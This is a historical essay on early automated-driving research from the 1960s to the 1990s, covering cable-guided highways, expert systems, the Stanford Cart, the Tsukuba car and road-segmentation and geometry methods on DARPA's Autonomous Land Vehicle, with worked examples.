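# Early AI and Rule-Based Automated Driving, 1960s to 1990s, and Why It Stalled

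## What had to be automated, and who tried

In automated driving, a machine rather than a person controls a road vehicle. Inventors demonstrated radio-controlled cars in the 1920s, and in the 1950s engineers steered cars along cables under the road surface. Between the 1960s and the 1990s, laboratories in the United States, Japan and Europe attempted the harder task of building a car that would use cameras to find its way along ordinary roads and a computer to decide what to do. Universities did much of the work, with money from armed forces, governments and carmakers. By the mid-1990s a few of these cars had covered long distances on public motorways with a person on board ready to take over. The effort stalled in the sense that none of these cars led directly to one that its owner could leave to drive itself, though much of the research continued.

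Weber's *Where to?* (2014), a history for the Computer History Museum in California, divides the machine's job into sensing, processing and reacting. Cameras existed in the 1960s, and so did motors that could turn a steering wheel, but nobody had the programs needed for processing. One program had to turn camera signals into a description of the road, the obstacles and the other traffic, a step that engineers call perception. Another had to use that description to decide what a driver should do next.

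### Three levels of driving

In 1985 the Dutch psychologist John Michon sorted a driver's tasks into three levels. *Modeling Driver Behavior* (Salvucci, 2006) describes these as classes of task that a driver has to interleave. Strategic tasks include planning a route. Tactical tasks involve choosing manoeuvres among other vehicles, such as overtaking or giving way. Operational tasks are the continuous control of steering and speed.

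Reece's doctoral thesis at Carnegie Mellon University, *Selective Perception for Robot Driving* (1992), applied these levels to robots. It gave the example of a hungry driver who has to turn left at a crossroads on the way to a pizza shop. Before the crossroads comes into view, the driver has finished the strategic part, which is choosing a route that turns left there and deciding to hurry. A computer could do all of this in advance with a map.

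The tactical part begins when the driver reaches the junction and finds a yield sign, with another car coming from the right. The map might show the junction but not the other car, whose distance and speed the driver has to judge. The driver also has to work out who should go first and choose between stopping and going. A traffic signal at the next junction may matter too, since a driver who goes may have to stop again almost at once.

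The rest is operational. The driver stays in the lane up to the crossing, follows a curved path across it and settles into the new lane, making small corrections with the wheel and pedals throughout.

Progress on the three levels was uneven. When Reece wrote, map-based navigation systems had gone from research projects to commercial products within a decade, and robots had driven on roads at 100 km/h. Such a robot could have followed the lane to the crossroads, found a path across and picked up the lane on the other side. It might also have braked for the car on the right if a collision was imminent. But it could not have read the signs and worked out whose turn it was. Five years later, Sukthankar (1997), in *Situation Awareness for Tactical Driving*, still called this reasoning a primary challenge, because the program has to choose a manoeuvre in real time from incomplete information about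 changing traffic.

### Guidance built into the road

Engineers tried to automate these tasks in four broad ways. They put the guidance into the road, wrote down rules for driving, described the road and the car's motion with equations, or trained a program on examples of human driving.

Engineers tried automating the road first because this spared the car most of the work of perception. General Motors' *Automated Highway System Demo '97* (1997) traces the company's interest to Futurama, its exhibit at the 1939 New York World's Fair, which imagined automated highways. Researchers at the electronics company RCA worked out how to build one and had a laboratory version by 1953. Zworykin and Flory's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway* explained how the full system would steer cars and keep them apart.

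The car steered by following a cable that ran down the middle of the lane and carried a high-frequency current. It had a pickup coil on each side, and a circuit subtracted one coil's signal from the other's. The signals cancelled out when the car was centred over the cable. If the car drifted, one signal grew and the other shrank, and the difference drove the power steering until the car was centred again.

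Keeping cars spaced apart needed more equipment. Engineers buried a row of wire loops in the lane, each about the size of a car. A vehicle passing over a loop changed its inductance, an electrical property that a roadside detector could measure. The detector then switched on antennas in the road behind the vehicle, creating what Zworykin and Flory called a "flying tail" of radio signal. A following car with a receiver would pick up the signal and ease off the accelerator or apply the brake. The car in front needed no special equipment, which mattered to RCA because it assumed that controlled and ordinary cars would have to share the road for years.

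Nebraska's Department of Roads tried the loops under real traffic from 1954. In 1957 it completed a 300-foot test section at a road junction outside Lincoln, where it demonstrated vehicle detection, warnings to following cars and guidance. *Hands off the wheel* (Hicks, 2021) describes a 1957 Chevrolet that held a straight course there with its windshield blacked out. RCA later ran full-size cars on a track at its Princeton laboratories. In the early 1960s Brown, RCA's head of research, wrote *Comments on an Electronic Highway* to appeal for a public test road. The paper reduced complete control to two functions: keeping the car in its lane and keeping it a proper distance behind the car ahead.

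That list is short compared with the pizza driver's task, covering most of the operational level but almost nothing of the tactical one. Zworykin and Flory had limited-access highways in mind, where there are no crossroads and a car can go a long way by staying in its lane and not hitting the car in front.

The obstacle was money. Brown thought that RCA could equip any highway and any vehicle immediately, but that there were too many miles of existing road and too many existing cars for rapid progress. Bunk's *The 100-Year History of Self-Driving Vehicles* puts the expected price at up to $200,000 per lane-mile, enough to add more than 40 percent to the cost of the US Interstate system, and reports little demand from drivers. The Henry Ford's *Electronic Control of Motor Vehicles on the Highway*, a museum record of the Nebraska project, also gives expense as the reason RCA's system never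 reached practical use.

Guided roads and self-guiding cars were competing approaches for most of the period. Bunk slightly oversimplifies in saying that attention moved in the 1960s from guided roads to computers that would let a car drive independently. Britain's Transport and Road Research Laboratory drove a Citroën over buried cables at 130 km/h in the 1960s and continued related research into the 1970s. The Drive's *Early Driverless Cars Used Underground Magnets to Test in California* recounts how the idea returned in the United States in the 1990s, with magnets in place of cables.

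### Rules, models and examples

A car without a cable has to get its information some other way, and the three remaining approaches differ in where the knowledge to interpret it comes from.

In a rule-based system, people write knowledge as "if this, then that" rules, and a program applies them. This is a form of symbolic AI, in which programs reason over explicit symbolic statements such as "the sign ahead is a yield sign". Rules suit the tactical level well, since traffic law is already a set of rules. Some psychologists thought rules were also a good way to model human drivers. In *Explanatory Pitfalls and Rule-Based Driver Models*, Michon judged rule-based modelling the most promising route to better theories of how people drive.

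A model-based system represents knowledge as equations. One set describes the shape of the road, such as how sharply the lane curves, and another describes how the car moves when the wheels turn. The program uses them to predict where the lane markings should appear in the next camera picture. It then searches that area and uses any difference between the prediction and the picture to correct its estimate of where the car is. The program doesn't need a statement like "the road bends left" to do this.

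The engineer Ernst Dickmanns and colleagues at the Bundeswehr University in Munich built the period's fastest camera-driven cars. These cars were mainly model-based, not expert systems, the type of rule-based program that drew the most attention in the 1980s, when the cars first drove. Expert systems were tools for reasoning about a situation, while holding a lane at speed is mostly a matter of measurement and control.

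In the fourth approach, the program gets its knowledge through training. A neural network is a program made of connected numerical units, and training on examples sets the strengths of the connections. For driving, each example could pair a picture of the road with how a human driver was steering at that moment. Programmers don't have to define what a lane marking is. By 1989, researchers at Carnegie Mellon were steering a vehicle with a neural network.

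The approaches could share a vehicle. A designer might use equations to hold the lane and rules to decide when to leave it.

### What an expert system is

An expert system is a rule-based system whose rules are meant to capture a human expert's knowledge. *An Overview of Expert Systems* (Gevarter, 1982), a survey for NASA, lists three parts. The knowledge base holds general facts and rules about the subject. The working memory holds information about the current case. A separate program, called the rule interpreter or inference engine, compares the rules with the working memory and applies those that fit.

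Three invented rules are enough to show how this would work for the car at the crossroads:

1. If the car is approaching a crossroads and a yield sign faces it, then the car must give way.
2. If the car must give way and another vehicle will reach the crossroads within five seconds, then the way is not clear.
3. If the way is not clear, then stop at the line.

Suppose the working memory contains three facts: the car is approaching a crossroads, a yield sign faces it, and a vehicle on the right will arrive in four seconds. The interpreter finds that rule 1 fits and adds "the car must give way" to the working memory. Rule 2 now fits too, and adds "the way is not clear". That triggers rule 3, and the car stops. Gevarter calls this forward chaining. The interpreter can also chain backward, starting from a possible conclusion such as "stop at the line" and working out which facts would have to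 be true to support it.

Rules based on expert knowledge were attractive partly because older methods had disappointed. AI programs of the 1960s and early 1970s often searched through possible solutions, but in real problems the number of possibilities grew too fast for any computer. Expert knowledge could narrow the search. Gevarter cites a chess ending, king and knight against king and rook, with roughly two million positions, in which about 30 well-chosen rules gave expert play.

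Expert systems also had the advantage of separating the rules from the interpreter that applied them. Conventional programs mix knowledge about a problem with the instructions for using it, but in an expert system a programmer could, at least ideally, add a rule about stop signs without changing anything else.

DARPA's *Strategic Computing* (1983), the plan for a large computing programme at the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, used a story about a radar to show why soldiers needed software that could be changed quickly. Enemy aircraft approached in groups of four and then split up in four directions, and the computer's tracking wavered around the middle of the group until it had lost all four. The fix was logically simple, but programmers at home took days to write and test new software and get it flown out to the field. DARPA expected that people could change the rules of an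 expert system much faster. They could also inspect its reasoning, because the program could display the chain of rules behind a decision.

Expert systems already worked in fields as far apart as medical diagnosis and locomotive maintenance. Looking back in *DARPA's Strategic Computing Program*, Nilsson (2013), an AI researcher at Stanford, agrees that the technology was showing great promise by the early 1980s. Automated driving seemed within reach. DARPA used the way a person finds a route through a city with a map and landmarks as one example of what an expert system could contain, and it planned an expert system to navigate its Autonomous Land Vehicle.

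Some of the difficulties were visible at the time. Getting the rules out of an expert's head could take weeks or months of interviews, according to Gevarter. Speed was also a problem. DARPA estimated that its vehicle would need about 6,500 rules and have to apply rules 7,000 times per second, while existing systems averaged 2,000 rules and applied 50 to 100 per second.

The crossroads example shows a more basic difficulty that faster computers alone would not remove. None of the three rules can produce the facts in the working memory. A doctor could type facts into a medical expert system, but a car would have to get them from its cameras, repeatedly, while moving. It would have to work out, for example, that the red and white patch is a yield sign, that the dark shape on the right is a vehicle, and that the vehicle will arrive in four seconds. DARPA's plan therefore called for a vision system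 to supply the expert system with a symbolic description of the surroundings.

### The main efforts

The projects below recur throughout the history of the period. Several overlapped, and some shared people, vehicles or money.

- 1939 to the early 1960s: General Motors and RCA develop the idea of guided roads in the United States, separately and together.
- 1964 to 1971: Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory works on the Stanford Cart, a small wheeled robot with a camera.
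- 1977: The Mechanical Engineering Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, presents a car that follows white street markings by camera.
- From 1983: DARPA plans and then funds the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a military test vehicle for computer vision and planning.
- From 1984: Carnegie Mellon University runs Navlab, a series of computer-driven vehicles.
- From 1986: Dickmanns's group in Munich tests VaMoRs, a Mercedes van, and from 1993 VaMP, a Mercedes saloon.
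- 1987 to 1995: PROMETHEUS, a European research programme, brings carmakers and universities together.
- 1991 to the late 1990s: The US Automated Highway System programme follows from an act of Congress that, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The National Automated Highway System That Almost Was*, authorised $650 million.

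## The first vehicles steered by camera

The Stanford Cart grew out of a plan for a far more capable vehicle. John McCarthy, the director of Stanford University's artificial intelligence laboratory, wanted to build an "automatic chauffeur". He explained in *Computer Controlled Cars* (1974) that a passenger would type in a destination and the car would drive there, so nobody on board would need to know how to drive. The car could also travel empty, so it could drop someone off on a busy street, park elsewhere and return when called. The 1974 date comes from a surviving computer file, and the essay may be a few years older.

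The car would carry a computer and a television camera, and would work from the same visual information as a human driver. Unlike a system of buried cables, it would need no changes to the roads, so the first buyer would benefit even if nobody else had such a car. The camera could also detect dogs, children, potholes and objects that had fallen from trucks, which a cable could not.

McCarthy thought existing computers were probably fast enough. A machine about as powerful as the PDP-10, a large computer of the time, would do, though it would fill a van and cost $400,000 to $800,000. He guessed that ten years of progress would cut the cost by a factor of ten, and that mass production would cut it by another factor of three.

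McCarthy thought writing the driving programs would be the hardest part of the job and would probably take the longest, but he called the time needed "very difficult to predict". The programs would have to identify people, animals, traffic police, signs, shadows, pieces of paper and cardboard boxes, among other things. He considered visual pattern recognition the most intricate single problem. He also wanted the cars to be five times safer than human drivers, and estimated that testing to demonstrate this would take about 25,000 car-years of driving.

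### Shakey and the emphasis on planning

Other researchers made planning their priority, ahead of vision. At the nearby Stanford Research Institute, engineers built Shakey, an indoor robot that moved among large, plain blocks. Nilsson (1969), in *A Mobile Automaton*, described programs for processing sensor data, storing information about the surroundings and planning actions. The National Research Council's *Technology Development for Army Unmanned Ground Vehicles* (2002) gives the example of a command to push a small block off a larger one. Shakey's planner could work out that the robot should find a wedge, push it against the larger block, roll up the wedge and then push the small block off.

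According to the review, the project treated perception as secondary and left it to research assistants. Yet each forward move of a few metres took about an hour, most of it spent processing pictures. Hindsight may have influenced this account, but Rodney Schmidt, a doctoral student in McCarthy's laboratory, described the same emphasis at the time. In *A Study of the Real-Time Control of a Computer-Driven Vehicle* (1971), he observed that Shakey's designers had concentrated on problem-solving, and that their robot had simple shapes to look at and no deadline, advantages that a moving car lacks.

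### Schmidt's line follower

Schmidt had started in 1967 with McCarthy's full goal, a car that needed no special road and no person on board. He soon decided that nobody knew enough to design one, and worked mainly on steering along a path and recognising places.

A mechanical engineering student had built Schmidt's vehicle in 1960–61 to study how a person on Earth could drive a vehicle on the Moon, according to *Stanford Cart* (Earnest, 2012), a history by the laboratory's former executive officer. It had four small wheels, electric motors and a television camera. The computer was too big to fit on it, so Schmidt built one radio link to send pictures to the laboratory and another to send steering commands back.

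The Cart took a picture about once a second. To find the white line, the program examined two narrow strips running across the picture. In each strip, a white line on a darker surface appears as a bright band with a sharp change in brightness on either side. The program slid a template of this pattern along the strip and noted where it fitted best. The best fit stays in the same place when the whole picture gets somewhat lighter or darker, which made the method less sensitive to lighting.

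The two positions gave the line's location and direction. But one of them might belong to another bright object, so the program checked a few points in between to see whether a line connected them. With a different template, it could look for a single jump in brightness, and Schmidt also got the Cart to steer by the edge of a building.

Searching whole strips was slow, so the program predicted where the line would appear next. It treated the Cart as a slow bicycle that moved along a circle set by its steering angle. From the speed and the angle, it calculated where the Cart would be a second later and where the line should then appear in the picture. The prediction was accurate to within about 10 percent of the picture's width. The program searched only a band around the predicted position, four times as wide as the last prediction error. This cut the computing time to about a tenth of a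 second per picture.

The steering rule combined two errors:

steering angle = a × (distance from the line) + b × (angle to the line)

In Schmidt's simulations, *a* was about 1 radian per metre and *b* was 2, with signs chosen to turn the Cart back towards the line. The first term was limited to 0.5 radians. If the Cart starts 1.5 metres to the right of the line and parallel to it, the first term would be 1.5 radians, but the limit holds it at 0.5, and the Cart turns left. When the Cart is heading towards the line at 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees, the second term is 2 × 0.25 = 0.5 and cancels the first. The wheels straighten, and the Cart keeps driving towards the line at that angle. About half a metre from the line, the first term starts to shrink, and the Cart gradually turns parallel again. Without the limit, a large enough error would have made the Cart drive in a small circle.

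The program also compared its predictions with what the camera showed, and used the differences to correct for misaligned wheels or a misaligned camera. In one simulated bend, this cut the average error from 47 to 18 centimetres. However, the program treated the line as straight, so it corrected for a bend as if it were a steering fault. After the bend, the simulated Cart ran to one side of the line until the program had undone its own correction. The simulations left out the picture analysis, so they tested only the steering.

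The real Cart followed a line at about 1.3 km/h. The National Research Council reports that it went about 15 metres before losing the line, and only if the line was clean, unbroken, evenly lit and free of sudden bends. Shadows were the most common problem. When the program couldn't find the line, it tried other brightness settings and other parts of the picture while the Cart continued on steering commands worked out in advance. Trying every combination took about ten seconds, and the Cart stopped if the commands ran out before the program found the line.

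Schmidt considered the guidance system successful, but Hans Moravec, the student who later took over the Cart, wrote in *Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation in the Real World by a Seeing Robot Rover* (1980) that it "worked occasionally." He pointed out that a light sensor close to the ground can follow a line fairly easily, while a raised camera also picks up a lot of high-contrast clutter.

Schmidt himself doubted that the work would lead to a car. Television cameras could handle a brightness range of about 60 to 1 within a picture, while the range between sunlight and deep shadow could exceed 500 to 1. He expected better electronics to solve that problem, but saw no similar solution for unexpected events. He gave the example of a driver who comes round a bend on a windy day and finds a large box in the road. Hitting an empty box is safer than swerving around it, but a box full of cement would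 wreck the car, and there might be a child inside. The driver can get a clue about what the box contains from how it moves in the wind.

Schmidt argued that driving requires an effectively unlimited amount of such common-sense knowledge, and that nobody could write it all down as a list of situations and responses. He called the hope of a computer-driven car that could share ordinary roads with human drivers "groundless", but acknowledged that this was conjecture because he had done no experiments on avoiding accidents. A cautious car could also stop for every large box without identifying its contents, though stopping suddenly in traffic is dangerous too.

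### Moravec's sliding camera

Moravec wanted the Cart to find its way around obstacles without a line to follow. For this it needed to know how far away things were, which a single picture doesn't directly show. Two pictures from different positions do, because nearby objects shift more between them than distant ones:

shift in the image = focal length × distance between cameras ÷ distance to the object

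Schmidt had used this relation to argue that stereo vision would be of little help to a car. With cameras 1 metre apart and a 12.5 mm lens, a house 100 metres away shifts by 12.5 × 1 ÷ 100 = 0.125 mm between the two pictures, about the spacing between neighbouring points in the picture. An error of one point could place the house at 50 metres. The method works better for objects a few metres away, which were the ones that mattered for the slow-moving Cart.

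Moravec first tried comparing pictures taken as the Cart rolled forward, but the program got the Cart's motion wrong 10 to 20 percent of the time. He found a better method while watching pet lizards, which swayed their heads from side to side before pouncing on a fly. He mounted the camera on a 52-centimetre track, and at each stop it took nine pictures, 6.5 centimetres apart.

The program chose about 30 small patches, or features, in the middle picture. A corner makes a good feature because its brightness changes in more than one direction. One part of a blank wall or a straight edge looks much like the next, so the program could easily match the wrong part. To score a patch, the program added up the squared differences in brightness between neighbouring points in each of four directions (horizontal, vertical and the two diagonals). The patch's score was the smallest of the four sums, and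 the program kept patches that scored higher than their neighbours.

Moravec's program then searched for the same patches in the other eight pictures, using small, blurred copies to find roughly the right area and sharper ones to fix the position. About 10 percent of matches were wrong in Moravec's sample pictures, but nine pictures make 36 pairs, and each pair gave a separate estimate of a feature's distance. Estimates from correct matches clustered together, while the wrong ones scattered. Moravec found that two or three correct matches out of eight were usually enough.

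The result was a sparse map of points, with no surfaces or named objects. The program drew a circle on the floor plan around each point that was high enough to be an obstacle and low enough for the Cart to hit, then looked for a short path between the circles to the destination. The Cart drove about a metre along this path, stopped and took nine new pictures. Its motors were too imprecise to show how far it had gone, so the program estimated the distance from how the features had shifted since the last stop.

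The Cart took 10 to 15 minutes to travel each metre and about five hours to complete a 20-metre course. Moravec reported three full runs. The two indoor runs were nearly perfect, although he had to end one early, partly because the battery was running down. The program never missed a chair in front of the Cart, but it missed plain white cardboard trees and rocks about half the time because their smooth sides had few features. Two other indoor attempts failed because the program did not detect a cardboard tree.

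The outdoor run went worse. In bright sun, the camera couldn't capture the glaring cardboard, the deep shadows and the grey areas between them clearly in one picture. Shadows also moved by up to half a metre while the computer was working. Their sharp edges were easy to pick out, so the program often tracked them even though they had moved. It repeatedly underestimated how far the Cart had travelled and mapped the same obstacles a second time in new places. Some of these duplicates blocked a path that was clear. Moravec restarted the program to erase the map, and the Cart then ran into a cardboard rock four metres ahead.

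Slow computing caused some of this, since shadows would hardly have moved between pictures taken a second apart. A programming oversight also contributed, because the program made a rough prediction of each move but did not use it when deciding which matches were reliable. When Moravec corrected this and ran the program again on the outdoor pictures, nearly all the position errors disappeared. By then the laboratory had moved to cramped new rooms, and he did not test the change on the Cart itself.

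### Instructions per metre

The Cart's speed gives a rough idea of how much computing this kind of vision needed. According to the National Research Council, the Cart took about 10 minutes per metre on a computer that ran at 1 MIPS (one million instructions per second), which is about 600 million instructions per metre. At the same amount of work per metre, a car travelling at 30 km/h, or 8.3 metres per second, would need about 5,000 MIPS. DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle had about 100 MIPS in 1989, according to the review.

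Experts later disagreed about how much computing power driving needs, and this figure rests on shaky assumptions. It assumes that the work per metre stays the same at higher speeds. A faster car has to look farther ahead, but it may not need nine new pictures for every metre. The figure also assumes that the computer spent all its time analysing pictures. Moravec estimated that about a third of the time went on getting usable pictures out of a poor digitiser, the device that turned the camera signal into numbers. Excluding that time lowers the total to about 3,300 MIPS. The calculation also does not measure how well the program worked, and a faster computer running the same program would still have missed cardboard trees.

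Sources also differ on the computer's speed. The same review elsewhere gives about 0.5 MIPS for the Cart, while Earnest gives about 2.5 MIPS for the KL10, the computer Moravec used. If the Cart took 10 minutes per metre, driving at 30 km/h could require between 2,500 and 12,500 MIPS.

Schmidt's line follower had needed about 90,000 instructions per metre, thousands of times fewer than Moravec's program. That figure comes from about a tenth of a second of computing per picture, at roughly 3 microseconds per instruction, with the Cart moving 37 centimetres between pictures. At 30 km/h, the same work would take less than 1 MIPS. Schmidt's program needed less computation mostly because it looked for one bright line near a predicted position, while Moravec's had to locate whatever was there.

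### The Tsukuba car

Engineers at the Mechanical Engineering Laboratory in Tsukuba, Japan, also kept the task narrow, and they used a real car. They developed their Intelligent Vehicle from the mid-1970s and demonstrated it in 1977. It processed images with hard-wired logic, circuits built to perform one fixed calculation. Such circuits are much faster than a program running on a general-purpose computer, but engineers have to alter them to change the calculation.

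Two cameras, one above the other, located obstacles by the same geometry that Moravec used. *A Recognition Method of 2 Dimensional Distribution of Obstacles* (Hirose, 1985) says the early system checked a strip 6.4 metres wide and 1 metre deep, about 9 metres ahead of the car. A car at 10 km/h crosses a metre in about a third of a second, so the circuits had to check the strip roughly three times a second to avoid leaving gaps.

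A later version covered distances from 5 to 20 metres. *Autonomous Navigation of the Vehicle with Vision System* (Yatabe, Hirose and Tsugawa, 1991) describes one control method in which the car used the vision system's output to look up a control command in a table. The car therefore didn't have to plan a path through a map as the Cart did. A second method steered it towards a series of target points along a route, using wheel rotations to track its position.

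Accounts of the car's performance differ. The National Research Council describes it as following white lines and other features at up to 30 km/h. The Tsukuba engineers also report 30 km/h, on a test track, but describe a system that detected obstacles. ITS Asia-Pacific's *1970 Intelligent Vehicle (Japan)*, a summary of a survey by Tsugawa, says the car drove at about 10 km/h while avoiding an obstacle. It attributes lane-following to a different Japanese vehicle of the late 1980s, which drove at 10 to 30 km/h. Later writers may therefore have combined the two.

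Even 10 km/h was about 2,000 times the Cart's speed. Special circuits account for part of the difference, and the rest came from extracting much less information from the camera images. The system could detect that something was in the way and roughly where, which was enough on a test track. It did not identify the object, so it would not have helped with Schmidt's box.

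## Finding the road in a picture

In the 1980s, American laboratories wanted vehicles that could follow a road even if it had no clean white line. Their programs therefore had to find the road surface itself, usually in three steps. They first classified each pixel in the picture as road or something else, which is called segmentation. They then traced the boundary of the road region, and finally calculated its position on the ground, in metres from the vehicle.

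### Telling road from dirt by colour

A colour camera gives three numbers for each pixel: the strength of its red, green and blue light. The simplest way to segment a picture is to combine the three into one score and compare it with a threshold. The aerospace company Martin Marietta did this on DARPA's Autonomous Land Vehicle, which it built and tested near Denver. Turk, Morgenthaler and colleagues (1987), in *Video Road-Following for the Autonomous Land Vehicle*, describe the rule, which is known as a linear discriminant:

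score = r × red + g × green + b × blue

The pixel counts as road if its score is below the threshold. The weights r, g and b set how much each colour matters. On the company's test road, the tarmac looked darker than the dirt beside it in red light but brighter in blue light, so subtracting blue from red widened the gap between the two surfaces. The engineers typically used weights of 0.5, 0 and −0.5, and called the method "Red minus Blue". Turk and Marra report in *Color road segmentation and video obstacle detection* that green was left out because it did little to separate road from dirt. The engineers chose a weighted sum partly because the vehicle's image processor could calculate one for a whole picture very quickly.

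The best weights changed with the weather, the season and the camera, so Turk and Marra worked out how to calculate them from the picture. On a graph with red on one axis and blue on the other, the road pixels form a long, thin ellipse, and the dirt pixels form another one beside it. A line parallel to the road's ellipse separates them well. Its angle θ to the red axis depends on how the red values R and blue values B of the road pixels scatter around their means, R̄ and B̄:

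tan 2θ = 2 Σ(R − R̄)(B − B̄) ÷ [Σ(R − R̄)² − Σ(B − B̄)²]

An angle of 45 degrees corresponds to red minus blue in equal parts.

Setting the threshold was harder. *The Autonomous Land Vehicle (ALV) Preliminary Road-Following Demonstration* (Lowrie, Thomas and colleagues, 1985) describes a first version that adjusted every picture to the same overall spread of brightness and then used a fixed threshold. This worked only if the road filled about the same share of every picture. The next version sampled 125 fixed points where the road was supposed to be and set the threshold from the average and spread of their scores. Shadows, potholes and patches of new tarmac distorted the average, and in bends some of the points landed on grass or dirt.

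In response, the engineers moved the sampling area to where the program expected the road to appear and replaced the average with the median of the 15 highest scores. Most of the problem areas scored lower than clean road, so they no longer affected the result much. Dirt on the road scored higher than clean road, so it remained a problem.

### Why one threshold fails

To see how a shadow affects this method, suppose that shade reduces red light to 30 percent of its sunlit value, green to 35 percent and blue to 40 percent. Blue falls least because shaded ground still receives light from the blue sky.

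| Surface | Red | Green | Blue | Red-minus-blue score | Blue as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunlit road | 150 | 140 | 120 | 15 | 0.29 |
| Shaded road | 45 | 49 | 48 | −1.5 | 0.34 |
| Sunlit dirt | 200 | 160 | 100 | 50 | 0.22 |
| Shaded dirt | 60 | 56 | 40 | 10 | 0.26 |

A threshold of 30 easily separates road from dirt when there are no shadows. No threshold works once shadows appear, because shaded dirt scores 10, between shaded road at −1.5 and sunlit road at 15. A threshold high enough to accept the sunlit road also accepts the shaded dirt, so the program draws a road that spreads into the verge. A threshold below 10 excludes the shaded dirt but also rejects all the sunlit road.

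Turk and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to use blue's share of the total light instead of the difference between red and blue:

blue ÷ (red + green + blue)

A shadow makes all three numbers smaller, so the blue share changes less than the numbers themselves. In the example, any threshold between 0.26 and 0.29 now separates road from dirt. Turk and colleagues found that using the blue share worked well in strong sunshine, when shadows caused errors with Red minus Blue. But this method assumes that light in the shade has nearly the same colour as sunlight. If the shade were bluer and the shaded dirt measured 40, 48 and 40, the dirt's blue share would be 0.31, higher than the sunlit road's, and this method would fail too.

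The other remedy, "shadow boxing", drew rectangles on the graph of red against blue, for example one around the sunlit road pixels and another around the shaded ones, so that shaded dirt could fall outside both. The engineers had considered a second threshold instead, but the camera recorded so little detail in the shade that small errors would have moved the threshold too much. By 1987 they had tested shadow boxing but had not driven the vehicle with it, and Red minus Blue was still their most dependable method.

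### Probabilities in place of a threshold

A Bayes classifier replaces the single dividing line with a calculation of how likely each pixel is to be road. It uses Bayes' rule, a standard result in probability:

P(road | colour) = P(colour | road) × P(road) ÷ [P(colour | road) × P(road) + P(colour | other) × P(other)]

Here P(colour | road) is the share of road pixels that have the colour, and P(road) is the share of the picture that the road normally fills. Suppose a certain grey makes up 2 percent of road pixels and 0.5 percent of all other pixels, and the road fills 40 percent of the picture. The top of the fraction is 0.02 × 0.4 = 0.008, and the bottom is 0.008 + 0.005 × 0.6 = 0.011. A pixel of that grey therefore has a 73 percent chance of being road.

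The program estimates these frequencies from sample pixels, usually by fitting a bell-shaped distribution to each group of similar colours. Sunlit and shaded road can be separate groups, so the classifier can handle all four surfaces in the table if the samples include them. It can't separate surfaces that are the same colour, such as a brown dirt road and the dead grass beside it.

The National Academies' *Historical Perspective*, an appendix to the 2002 review of army vehicles, links a Bayes classifier to the Autonomous Land Vehicle's top speed of 20 km/h in 1987. But Turk and colleagues report that the vehicle had already reached 20 km/h in October 1986, on a stretch without obstacles, so that speed may not have depended on the classifier.

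### From the picture to the ground

After segmentation, each pixel in the Martin Marietta program's picture was marked as either road or not road. The program started in the bottom quarter of the picture, moved upwards until it met a boundary, and then followed the boundary in both directions. An artificial horizon near the top stopped it from following the road's edges into the sky. It kept up to ten points on each side of the road, chosen to be roughly evenly spaced on the ground.

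A point in a picture gives a direction from the camera but no distance. The simplest way to get a distance is to assume that the vehicle stands on a flat plane that continues ahead of it. The line of sight then meets the ground at

distance = camera height ÷ tan(angle below the horizon)

A point's angle below the horizon depends on the camera's tilt and the point's position in the picture. The vehicle's camera pointed about 17 degrees below the horizon, so a point 10 degrees above the centre of the picture would be about 7 degrees below the horizon.

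This calculation is very sensitive to the angle. For a camera 2.5 metres up, a point on the ground 20 metres away is 7.1 degrees below the horizon. If the vehicle's nose rises or dips by one degree and the program doesn't correct for this, it will calculate the distance from 8.1 or 6.1 degrees instead, and place the point at about 17.5 or 23 metres. The same error moves a point at 40 metres to about 31 or 56 metres.

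Errors like this were likely because the body of the Autonomous Land Vehicle rocked on its undercarriage. When the vehicle drove uphill or downhill, the camera's angle to the road changed, and the program calculated that parallel road edges converged or diverged. The engineers planned to add sensors to measure the rocking, but these would not help when the road ahead sloped differently from the road under the wheels.

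### Bends and hills

Before the flat-ground method, Martin Marietta used one from the University of Maryland that was meant to handle slopes. In a picture, the two sides of a straight road run towards a single point, called the vanishing point. The direction from the camera to that point is the direction of the road.

The program divided the road's edges into short straight pieces and matched each piece on the left with one on the right. It assumed that the road was flat for the first 15 to 20 feet, and that every pair of pieces was parallel in the real world. Each pair's vanishing point then gave the slope and direction of one flat slab of road, and the program joined the slabs end to end. It also gave each slab a confidence score based on its width:

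confidence = 100 × (1 − (known width − calculated width) ÷ known width)

On a road 6 metres wide, a slab that came out at 4.5 metres would score 75.

Small defects in the edge could ruin the calculation. Lowrie and colleagues describe a pothole at the side of the road that made a pair of edge pieces spread apart with distance instead of coming together. This put their vanishing point below them in the picture, and the calculated road folded back over the vehicle. The program checked for such folds by testing whether each point along the road was farther away than the last. If one wasn't, the program discarded the result and took another picture.

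In *Inverse Perspective of a Road from a Single Image*, a report from the same Maryland laboratory, DeMenthon (1986) identified more general faults. The program had to match pieces directly opposite each other on the road, but it could not identify them without already having the road's shape. In a bend, there might be no parallel pair to find. Engineers keep roads nearly level from side to side, so a road that turns while climbing also twists, and flat slabs cannot reproduce a twisted surface.

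Martin Marietta's engineers found that the flat-ground method was much faster and good enough for their road at the speeds they had reached by 1986. It also handled each point separately, so one bad edge point did not spoil the others. But it made the road appear to widen with distance on hills and narrow with distance in valleys.

They used this fault to correct the method. Their "hill-and-dale" model assumed that the road had a constant width. It measured the width between the two nearest edge points on flat ground, then raised or lowered each later pair of points until they were the same distance apart. By similar triangles, the change in height is

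height above flat ground = camera height × (1 − true width ÷ width on flat ground)

If a program assumes the ground is flat and calculates that a 6-metre road is 6.6 metres wide at some point, and its camera is 2.5 metres above the ground, it will estimate that this part of the road is 2.5 × (1 − 6 ÷ 6.6), or about 23 centimetres, higher than it had assumed.

A segmentation error can produce a false hill. If the program mistakes 30 centimetres of dirt on each side for road, it finds the same 23-centimetre rise on level ground. On fairly straight, hilly roads, Turk and colleagues reported better results than when they assumed flat ground, but only when the segmentation was good. In curves, the program could pair the wrong points and measure the width at a slant, and at junctions the road itself widens.

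DeMenthon's "zero-bank" method dealt with the pairing problem. He modelled a road as a series of level lines of equal length, crossing a centre line at right angles like railway sleepers. The ends of each line had to lie on the road's edges in the picture. Given one line and a point on one edge, these conditions led to a cubic equation for the distance to the next line. If the equation had more than one usable solution, the program chose the one that changed the slope least.

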